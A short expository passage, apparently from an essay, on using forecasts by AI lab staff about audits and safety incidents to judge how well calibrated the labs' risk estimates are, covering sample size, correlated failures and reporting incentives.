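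A single year of results from five labs would show very little. If each lab had an independent 10% chance of an incident, there would be a 41% chance of at least one, so one incident would not prove that the estimates were too low. Twenty different questions about each lab would give 100 outcomes. If every estimate were 10%, about ten events should happen, and 20 independent events would be strong evidence that the labs were too optimistic. But the events might not be independent, because one weakness could cause several incidents, so researchers would need results from several years.

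Rewarding accurate predictions could encourage careful answers, but an employee who had predicted a safe year might then be less willing to report an incident. Paying small rewards only for accurate predictions about other labs would reduce this danger.

If staff accurately predicted audit results and minor incidents, their confidence in their own lab would be more credible. That accuracy would be weaker evidence about catastrophes, which might come from abilities that no current model has. An engineer could predict ordinary security failures very well and still misjudge a much more capable system.
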